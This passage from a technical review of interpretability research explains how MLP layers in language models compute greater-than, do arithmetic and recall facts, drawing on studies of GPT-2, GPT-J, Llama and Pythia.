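where $a(YY)$ is its activation for that start year and $u_y$ is a fixed number for each ending. The start year can make this pattern stronger or weaker, but it can't change its shape.

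To compute greater-than, the model must raise the logits of a different set of end years for each start year. Suppose the possible end years are 20, 40 and 60. If the war began in year 30 of the century, the model should raise 40 and 60, a pattern of $(0, 1, 1)$. If it began in year 50, the model should raise only 60, a pattern of $(0, 0, 1)$. A single neuron can only scale one fixed pattern, and neither of these is a multiple of the other, so it can't produce both.

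Two neurons can do this if one adds $(0, 1, 0)$ whenever the start year is below 40 and the other adds $(0, 0, 1)$ whenever it is below 60. For a start year of 30, both are active and their outputs sum to $(0, 1, 1)$. For 50, only the second is active. Producing a perfect step for all 97 start years this way would take at least 96 neurons, but fewer can approximate it.

Hanna and colleagues found roughly this in MLP 10. They patched the direct contribution of each of its 3,072 neurons and examined those that mattered most. The third most important neuron contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50, but has a distinct pattern for the others. The fourth raises late years for every start year. The tenth lowers every year if the start year is in about the last ten years of the century, when few valid end years remain.

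The summed contributions of the top ten neurons in MLP 10 only roughly match greater-than. The sums for the top 100 and top 200 come closer, with a visible jump right after the start year. Hanna and colleagues report similar behaviour in the other MLPs, though they studied only MLP 10 closely.

The analysis shows which years a neuron raises and how the neurons' outputs combine, but not how the layer's input makes a neuron active for some start years and inactive for others. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) offers some evidence about what triggers this computation. It ranks 9,208 units derived from the MLPs' output matrices by their contribution to greater-than, then collects the passages of ordinary text where the top units respond most strongly. The highest-ranked unit in layer 10 responds to text such as "published in 1758", and GPT-5.5 labelled it "numeric/year".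 This fits the role that Hanna and colleagues gave the layer, but it doesn't show what the unit does with the years.

### Where the circuit works and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts that call for a two-digit number. The last column of the table gives the share of performance that remains when they ablate everything outside the original circuit.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small favours | Original circuit |
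|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Larger numbers, correctly | 98.8% |
| A price range that starts at 1732 dollars | Larger numbers, correctly | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Larger numbers, correctly | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Larger numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Larger numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
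| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32, wrongly | Not used |

For the rising sequence, adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised the figure to 90.3%. The model therefore seems to use an extended version of the same circuit for this task rather than a separate one.

The fourth and fifth prompts call for a smaller number, but the circuit still makes larger numbers more likely. In these cases, patching the circuit's components improves the model's answers. The greater-than circuit could solve the last prompt, but the model uses a different set of heads and MLPs and repeats the number.

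The same circuit also led the model to mostly predict a number larger than the last one when Hanna and colleagues gave it a few random years from the same century. This tendency weakened as the sequence got longer, and in sequences of 20 years the model favoured neither larger nor smaller numbers.

The circuit isn't specific to sentences about wars, but it also isn't a general tool that activates when the model has to compare numbers. A separate computation determines whether it activates. The "1701" test can't show how that computation works, because both prompts call for a larger number.

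### A lookup table or a comparison?

Hanna and colleagues could not determine whether the MLPs compare numbers or look up stored answers. In a lookup table, the heads would supply "32" and the MLPs would make a memorised set of later years more likely. A general comparison would instead use the order of the numbers, and one would then expect the model to handle "less than" and "equal to" as well.

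They did find that the model represents the order of the years. When they plotted the input to MLP 8 along its two main directions of variation, the 97 start years lay in sequence along a curve. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, showed the same structure, unlike that of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit. Most of this order is already present in the token embeddings, although the years 02 to 09 form a separate cluster there.

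An ordered representation would make the comparison easier, since a neuron could respond to all the years on one side of a threshold. But when the researchers ablated the directions they had plotted, performance changed little. They also used LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from a model's activations, to remove the year information that a linear readout could extract from the heads' output. The model still scored 64.7%, which is 79% of its original score.

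This is a serious gap in the account, because if the MLPs get the comparison year from the heads, removing that information should do far more damage than it did. The MLPs might use information about the year that a linear readout can't extract, or they might get it from components outside the circuit. The circuit's score of 72.7% makes the second explanation less plausible, since everything outside the circuit received the wrong year in that test. But components that normally contribute little could matter more once the main route is damaged, as happens with backup heads.

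The failures on "smaller than" and on backwards time spans are evidence against a general comparison mechanism. The successful transfer to prices is weak evidence either way, because that prompt uses the same two-digit numbers and a lookup table would transfer just as well. A better test would use numbers whose order the model couldn't have memorised, but these are hard to find among a hundred common tokens. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

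### What the heads alone would have explained

An account of the heads alone would correctly describe how GPT-2 small finds the start year and copies it to the end of the prompt. But copying alone would produce the answer "32", which the task counts as wrong, and it doesn't explain why 33 is more likely than 31.

The heads in GPT-2 small mostly write the start year itself, although attention heads could compute greater-than without MLPs. A head could attend to "32" and apply a matrix that raises the logits of every later year, using the kind of fixed table that the analysis of attention-only transformers relies on.

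A faithfulness test that left all the MLPs running, as in the indirect-object case, probably wouldn't have revealed the omission, because the MLPs would still have made the comparison.

Some recent papers still describe the circuit in terms of heads. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. GPT-2 small put 85.5% of its probability on valid years and DistilGPT-2 put 75.0%, so the smaller model retained 87.7% of the performance. They call GPT-2 small's head 9.1 the "comparison head". They found that head 4.1 in DistilGPT-2 has a very similar attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945, and conclude that the comparison mechanism moved to layer 4.

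An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not how the model uses it. Both heads attend to the start year, as we would expect of heads that copy it. The similarity may also exist simply because DistilGPT-2's layers, including the MLPs, started out as copies of every other layer of GPT-2. MLPs 9 and 10 are among the top contributors in GPT-2 small by Faumi and Sumanathilaka's attribution scores, as are MLPs 4 and 5 in DistilGPT-2. But their patching tests for this task covered only two early heads, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified the full circuit.

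In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that two heads, 9.1 and 10.7, "drive the numeric comparison computation" in GPT-2 small. Only head 9.1 is in the original circuit. The paper's method looks for directions that the gradients of a task's loss share across many prompts, then uses them to rank heads and MLP weight matrices. They picked these two heads because, among the twelve tasks studied, the heads were important mainly for the greater-than tasks. An MLP that compared numbers could fail this criterion if it was also important for other tasks.

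The two heads also have a modest effect. Restricting the residual stream to their directions raised the logit difference on the year task by 0.32, compared with 0.99 for nine early heads used across all the tasks. The main causal test in Zhang and colleagues' paper patches only attention heads, so it can't measure how much the MLPs contribute. The results suggest that the two heads are unusually specific to comparing numbers, which is compatible with the MLPs making the comparison.

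Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to Pythia-160M, another 12-layer model, and described the comparison there as "broad and MLP-mediated". They treat this as a major difference from GPT-2 small, but Hanna and colleagues' patching results show that GPT-2 small also relies heavily on MLPs. The evidence from Pythia is also fairly weak. A single MLP component raised the logit difference on the year task by 0.55, which was not statistically significant, and a random set of 22 components raised it by 0.46.

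## Arithmetic: what is found when the MLPs are opened

Larger models divide the work of arithmetic much as GPT-2 small divides the year task. Attention heads move the numbers to the last position, and MLPs compute the answer from them. Researchers have analyzed the arithmetic MLPs in more detail, explaining the role of single neurons and, in small models trained only to add, describing the MLP's computation as an integral.

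### Telling operands from results

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked models questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?". They studied GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. They patched the output of one attention or MLP layer, at one token position, from a first question into a second question with different numbers. If $r$ is the result of the first question and $r'$ that of the second, the layer's score is

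$$\frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)}+\frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right)-1$$

where $P$ is the model's probability before patching and $P^*$ the probability after it. The score is zero if patching changes nothing, and a high score means that the patched output pushes the model towards the first question's result.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the first MLP scored highly at the positions of the numbers, and attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 scored highly at the last position. But the two questions in each pair differ in their numbers as well as their results, so a layer could score highly just by carrying the numbers. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with pairs that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Inserting the numbers 25 and 7 should still disturb the second calculation, but inserting the result 32 should change nothing.

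The table gives the share of all MLP effects that came from MLPs in the second half of the network at the last position. (For the two LLaMA models, the results were single digits only.)

| Pairs of questions | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different results | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Same result | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

The late MLPs lost most of their share when the result stayed the same, while the attention layers with the largest effects hardly changed. This is good evidence that attention carries the numbers and the late MLPs produce the result. The 40.2% compares MLPs only with other MLPs and sums logarithms of the scores, so it isn't the MLPs' share of the whole calculation.

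Late MLPs also mattered much less when GPT-J only had to copy a number or answer a factual question. Their share was 8.7% for questions of the form "Paul has 5 apples and 3 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" and 4.2% for factual questions. In Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuning raised the late MLPs' share for problems with three numbers from 13.5% to 24.7%, and the model's accuracy from 0.9% to 39.7%.

These experiments show where the result first appears, but they treat each layer as a whole and can't show how it gets there.

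### Neurons that follow simple rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of MLP layers, mainly in Llama3-8B, a 32-layer model. It uses short prompts such as "226 - 68 =" that the model answered correctly.

Only six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. Three of these heads served all four operations. One copies the first number to the last position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. Blocking attention to those positions in earlier layers made no difference, so each of the three heads seems to copy information about a single token. An account of these heads would explain how "226", "-" and "68" reach the last position, but not how the model computes 158.

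When only these heads and all the MLPs were left intact, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96. A linear classifier could recover the answer from the residual stream only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, where the circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs. Nikankin and colleagues then split each of these MLPs' outputs into contributions from individual neurons and measured the effect of patching each neuron. Faithfulness remained high when they kept only about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) and replaced the others with their averages.

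This is a large reduction, but the test kept all the neurons in most of the MLPs before layer 16 (a separate test suggested that 1% of the neurons in the first MLP are enough). The score can also be high even when the model's answer is wrong, because it is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the score is 0.95.

Most of the important neurons responded to patterns that a person can recognise:

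| Type | When the neuron is active | Example in Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Subtraction results between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | Operands that leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits | Results with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, raises the logit of 0 |
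| Several results | The result belongs to a small set (division only) | – |

Some of these neurons respond to the result and directly raise the logits of matching answers. Others respond to one of the two numbers and write information that later layers can use. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

They matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one rule. To test a rule that covers, say, 1,000 prompts, they took the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron was most active (for some rules, activity was weighted by how much the neuron raised the right answer) and required the rule to cover at least 60% of them. This test is demanding for narrow rules but easy for broad ones. For example, half of all prompts start with an even number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still have about a 50% overlap with the rule "the first number is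 even".

### An invented example: 47 + 38

The following neurons are made-up examples of the types in the table. Each is active because 47 + 38 = 85 fits its rule, and each raises the logits of every answer that fits that rule.

| Rule | 75 | 84 | 85 | 87 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 80 and 89 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Result ends in 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Result is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
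| Result between 84 and 93 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

None of the four neurons singles out 85, but their sum does. Removing the neuron for results that end in 5 would leave 85 tied with 87, while removing any other single neuron wouldn't change the answer. Removing both range neurons would leave 75, 85 and 95 tied.

Nikankin and colleagues found a similar mixture of dependence and redundancy. When they set all neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other prompts. Removing neurons from several rules that fit a given prompt lowered accuracy much more, and much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

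Prompts that the model answered incorrectly had slightly more matching neurons, but those neurons raised the right answer a little less. A shortage of matching neurons therefore doesn't seem to cause the errors.

These ablations show that the labels help predict which neurons matter for which prompts, but not that the rules are accurate descriptions. Testing their accuracy would require setting each neuron to the value its rule predicts and checking whether the model still gets the answer right.

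The account also doesn't explain what happens before the neurons. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 has to respond to both 47 + 38 and 21 + 4, even though the numbers being added have no final digits in common. Describing it as a neuron for results ending in 5 assumes that something has already combined the two numbers.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer an explanation of how the numbers are combined. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and found that the residual stream at a number $a$ is close to a fixed linear map of

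$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right] \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each period $T$ places the number on a circle, and the term $a$ places it along a line. A line and one circle make a helix, so the paper calls the combination of a line and several circles a generalised helix.

Adding numbers then means adding angles. On the circle with period 10, 47 is at 7/10 of a turn and 38 is at 8/10. Together they make 15/10 of a turn, which is the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, 47/100 and 38/100 of a turn make 85/100. The first circle gives the last digit precisely, and the second gives the sum's approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that using the circles makes addition more robust than using the line alone. In their test, adding positions along the best-fitting line got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right,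 compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

However, a model can't add two angles by adding the two vectors. It needs something like

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

which contains products. The residual stream only adds, so a nonlinear component has to produce them, and in GPT-J the evidence points to the MLPs:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the representations of $a$ and $b$ to the last position.
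2. MLPs 14 to 18, with a little help from heads, turn them into the representation of $a+b$.
3. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads turn that representation into logits.

The boundary between the second and third steps agrees with the earlier findings on GPT-J. Stolfo and colleagues found that MLPs 14 to 18 had the largest effect at the last position when the arithmetic result stayed the same, and MLPs 19 and 20 had the largest effect when it changed.

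Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their formula by replacing the residual stream at the first number with the fitted helix. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer on a prompt that originally contained a different number. The best layer gave an increase of 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations, 6.13 for the nine directions along which the activations vary most, and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. The helix did less well on some other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, its increase was 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activations and 6.65 for the nine directions.

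They applied the same kind of test to neurons. With all but about 1% of GPT-J's neurons set to their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. Replacing the inputs of the other 1% with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ preserved about 75% of that performance. The fitted waves therefore capture most of what these neurons respond to.

The mechanism behind the second step is still unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the identity above, but they could not isolate that computation in the model. They can describe the inputs and outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 and identify which neurons matter, but they cannot explain how the neurons' outputs add up to the correct angle.

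### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 has a period of 10, and one that responds to a given remainder after division by 5 has a period of 5. Both would count as rule-following neurons in one paper and periodic neurons in the other.

Neurons that respond to a range of results are harder to reconcile with a periodic description. A neuron that responds to results between 80 and 89 should be inactive at 185, whereas a neuron with a period of 100 that is active at 85 should be active again at 185. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only two-digit numbers, where a peak of a long-period wave can look like a range. Testing the same neurons on larger numbers could distinguish the two descriptions, but GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, which would complicate the test.

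The accounts disagree mainly about whether the neurons form a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, each contributing a little. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads it out. Two independent experiments on the layers of GPT-J agree with each other, which supports such an order. But the rule-based account also has some order, since it includes neurons that respond to one operand and pass information on to later layers.

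The rules cover four operations and several models (two Llama models, GPT-J and Pythia), but only ablations support them. The periodic account has passed a stricter test, in which a formula replaces the activations, but mostly for addition in GPT-J. In Llama3.1-8B, the representation of $a+b$ explained less of the activity at the last position, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model probably uses a modified algorithm. They note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B don't look like those in GPT-J.

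One possible reason is that Llama models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two different functions of its input. Such a neuron could form products like $\cos x\cos y$ more directly than a GPT-J neuron.

GPT-J's mistakes fit both accounts. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. On the periodic account, these answers are in the right position on three of the four circles. On the rule-based account, they satisfy the rules about the last digit but fail those about ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the answers that were 10 too low came from a failure to carry, and found no sign that they did.

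### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If the late neurons do arithmetic, they should also do it when the problem is written in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), using three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, found the most important neurons for each form separately, and compared the lists. The overlap was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they added less important ones.

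They then kept only the shared neurons in the later MLPs and replaced the others with averages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to the full model's for addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more neurons.

Naganna and colleagues left every attention head and all MLPs before layer 16 running in their test, so they claim sufficiency only for the late MLPs. The indirect-object test did the reverse, leaving all the MLPs running.

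The faithfulness score also depends on its baseline. Zero faithfulness is defined as the performance with all heads and all MLPs ablated, so the shared neurons' score includes whatever the untouched parts of the model contribute. Suppose the normalised logit is 1.0 in the full model, 0.9 with only the shared late neurons, 0.6 with no late neurons and 0.3 with everything ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.6/0.7, or 86%. Measured from the model without late neurons, it would be 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Randomly chosen sets of neurons did consistently worse, which shows that the shared neurons matter but doesn't remove this inflation.

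Another experiment used calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of separate circuits. The result shows that the later layers can use these activations regardless of form. But many of the copied neurons directly promote the right answer, so the intervention partly supplies that answer. The original error could still lie earlier, for example in a head that moved the wrong number from a word problem.

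The neurons' roles also varied more across the three forms than the set of neurons did. On average over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same rule types in all three forms. This measure is strict because one neuron can match several types. A looser measure, which counts partial overlap between pairs of forms, averaged 0.75 out of 1.

### An MLP that computes an integral

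The most complete explanation of an MLP here comes from models far simpler than GPT-J. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. They fixed the attention weights, so the heads could only average the two numbers' representations. The MLP had 512 neurons with the ReLU function, which sets negative inputs to zero.

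These models also place numbers on circles. For a given frequency $k$ (which includes the factor $2\pi/59$), $a$ and $b$ are at the angles $ka$ and $kb$. Their average lies along the direction halfway between them:

$$\tfrac12(\cos ka+\cos kb) = \cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},$$

and similarly for the sines. The answer needs the angle $k(a+b)$, so the MLP has to double the angle. Earlier research had established that it does, by running the model on every possible input. Yip and colleagues worked out how.

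Almost every neuron uses mainly one frequency. It responds most strongly to one direction on that circle, which an angle $\phi$ describes, and the way it affects the possible answers $c$ depends on almost exactly $2\phi$. Leaving aside the factor $\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}$, a neuron adds to the logit of $c$ an amount proportional to

$$\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi).$$

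The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so summing over the neurons is close to integrating over $\phi$:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Substituting $\theta=\phi+\frac{k(a+b)}{2}$ turns the last cosine into $\cos(2\theta-k(a+b-c))$, which splits into a $\cos2\theta$ part and a $\sin2\theta$ part. The sine part integrates to zero by symmetry, leaving $\cos(k(a+b-c))$ times the constant $\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta=\frac23$. The result is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 59, so the correct answer gets the highest logit. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve. Its weights set the rectangle's width, and its activation helps set the height.

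This explanation can be checked without running the model on every input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 (after separating out the linear half of the ReLU), so the neurons' angles and weights put a limit on how far the rectangles' total area can be from the true area. The limit holds for all $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the time to compute it grows with the number of neurons, not with the number of input pairs.

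For Yip and colleagues, this distinguishes an explanation from a description. You could run any MLP on all 3,481 pairs of numbers and list its outputs without learning anything about how it works. A language model has far too many possible inputs to do even that. A bound can be derived from the weights only if the explanation captures some real structure in them.

The bounds are loose. In the main model, the relative error of the approximation was between 0.03 and 0.05 for the four frequencies, but the proven bounds were between 0.48 and 0.70. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in neighbouring rectangles that partly cancel, which they couldn't bound efficiently. The bounds also apply to the integral and don't by themselves guarantee that the model answers correctly.

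The integral explains only part of the MLP. It predicts weak logits whenever $\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}$ is close to zero, but a formula without that factor fits the model's logits better ($R^2$ of 0.98 compared with 0.86). The neurons also contain a smaller wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer in just those cases. Of 151 models trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100 models, the approximation error was below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies.

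This integral explains the step from two positions on a circle to the position of their sum. That step closely resembles the one that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. GPT-J may perform the step differently, though, because its heads attend selectively and it spreads the step over several MLPs.

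## Factual recall and early MLPs as lookup tables

Unlike addition, which follows a rule that an MLP can exploit, the association between the name "Space Needle" and Seattle follows no rule. Most of the evidence suggests that models store such associations in MLPs in the early and middle layers. Attention heads then carry the output of those MLPs to the end of the prompt. Researchers know much less about how the MLPs produce the right association, and there may be less to discover than there was for arithmetic.

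### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues searched for these associations in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They used causal tracing, the restoration test that Zhang and Nanda later re-examined. They corrupted the subject's embeddings with noise, set chosen activations back to their clean values, and measured how much probability the right answer regained.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of these at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. (The MLP peak was much weaker when Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects instead of adding noise.)

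To separate the residual stream's contents from what the MLPs do with them, Meng and colleagues also restored the stream at the last subject token while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs instead did not cause this change. So clean information about the name helps in the early layers only if MLPs in the middle layers can process it, and they have finished doing so by the higher layers.

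*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, but also finds that the earliest attention layers had a strong effect at the last subject token, probably because the model was joining the tokens of a name into one unit.

### Why successful edits say little about location

If a middle MLP stores the fact, changing its weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tried this with a method called ROME. They treated the matrix $W_{out}$ of one MLP as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value $v_*$ is an output that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The edited matrix is

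$$\hat W = W_{out} + \frac{(v_* - W_{out}k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises which keys occur together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. Any key $k$ for which $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$ is zero still returns its old value. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, though, so this score alone is weak support for the theory behind ROME.

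In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J could recall and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Edits at layers 4 to 9 also worked on facts that tracing placed at layers 16 to 20.

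The 0.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. These high scores also weaken the original argument, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 isn't evidence that the fact was stored there.

Meng and colleagues had already partly answered this objection in the 2022 paper by conjecturing that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. That doesn't explain why edits also worked in early and late layers. A simpler explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose an unedited layer adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit elsewhere adds 12 to that of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", but the old fact is still in its weights. On this explanation, editing measures where one can override a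 fact, and tracing measures which activations carry it in normal use.

Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to locate information. They reject it only as a guide to choosing which layer to edit. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, an overview from the group of one of Meng's co-authors, interprets the critique to mean that many parameters and layers take part in recalling a fact. The restoration experiments don't depend on editing, so their evidence for the MLPs' role still holds.

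### From subject to attribute in three steps

Tracing shows that MLPs matter at the subject, but the model has to produce the answer at the end of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how information gets from one to the other. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

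"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" first blocked the last token in GPT-2 XL from attending to parts of the prompt, over nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention in earlier layers to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject.

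By then the representation at the subject's last token contains much more information about the subject than its name. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this representation and checked the 50 highest-scoring tokens against Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers nearly half of the 50 matched, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

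To find the source of these attributes, they set the outputs of ten consecutive layers at that token to zero. Zeroing early MLPs lowered the share of matching tokens by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%. Average activations in GPT-2 are often far from zero, so some of the 88% drop may come from general disruption to the model, but the gap between MLPs and attention is still large.

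In the last step, attention heads pick out the attribute needed to complete the prompt. Geva and colleagues counted an "extraction" whenever the token that a layer's output favoured most was the model's final answer. Attention layers did this at least once in 68.2% of prompts and MLP layers in 31.3%. Before a head extracted the answer, it ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject token, so the heads weren't just copying the subject's most prominent attribute. Giving the heads representations of the subject from earlier layers reduced extraction by up to half.

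MLPs thus enrich the subject, the relation arrives, and attention heads then extract the answer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that extraction for prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" involves several independent mechanisms, whose contributions to the answer add up. A single path from subject to answer is therefore a simplification, even if each step is real.

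### From an athlete's name to a sport

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts, examined the MLPs that do the enrichment in more detail. It studied a narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, had to complete prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

In the second post, the Google DeepMind team replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and checked how often the result still named the right sport:

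| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything up to layer 16 at the last name token, then a linear readout | 98% |
| Only the name as input, attention averaged out from layer 2, same readout | Up to 94% |
| The same, but stopping after MLP 6 | 85% |
| Two-token names only, with the tokens' vectors simply added before MLPs 2 to 6 | 86% |

The first row is 100% because the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Some of the model's correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The last row also uses a filtered set of names, so its one-point lead over the row above is not meaningful.

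The linear readout comes from the model's own weights. Head 16.20 attends from the end of the prompt to the last name token, and multiplying its weights by the unembedding vectors of the three sports gives a test for each sport. The readout was about 90% accurate on the residual stream as early as layer 6. It worked nearly as well when the model had seen only the athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't require it.

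The remaining circuit has three stages. Attention heads in the first two layers copy the first name to the surname's position, where the residual stream is roughly the sum of a vector for "Michael" as a first name and one for "Jordan" as a surname. Five MLPs, with about 50,000 neurons in total, turn this sum into a vector that represents the athlete. This stage uses no attention, so the MLPs do the whole lookup. A linear map then extracts the sport from that vector.

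### Why adding up the tokens is not enough

A lookup table here means a map whose outputs for combinations of tokens one can't derive from its outputs for single tokens. A short argument shows why names need one. Suppose the model gave each first name and each surname a basketball score, and answered "basketball" whenever the two scores added up to more than some threshold $T$. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, so

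$$s(\text{Michael}) + s(\text{Jordan}) > T, \qquad s(\text{Tim}) + s(\text{Duncan}) > T.$$

The four scores together exceed $2T$. "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" use the same four scores, so at least one of these names must also score above $T$. Any model that adds up evidence from single tokens will make such mistakes, and avoiding them requires a nonlinear step.

The simplest such step is a neuron that computes a logical AND. If two inputs are 1 when the first name is Michael and when the surname is Jordan, and 0 otherwise, then a ReLU neuron with input

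$$\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1$$

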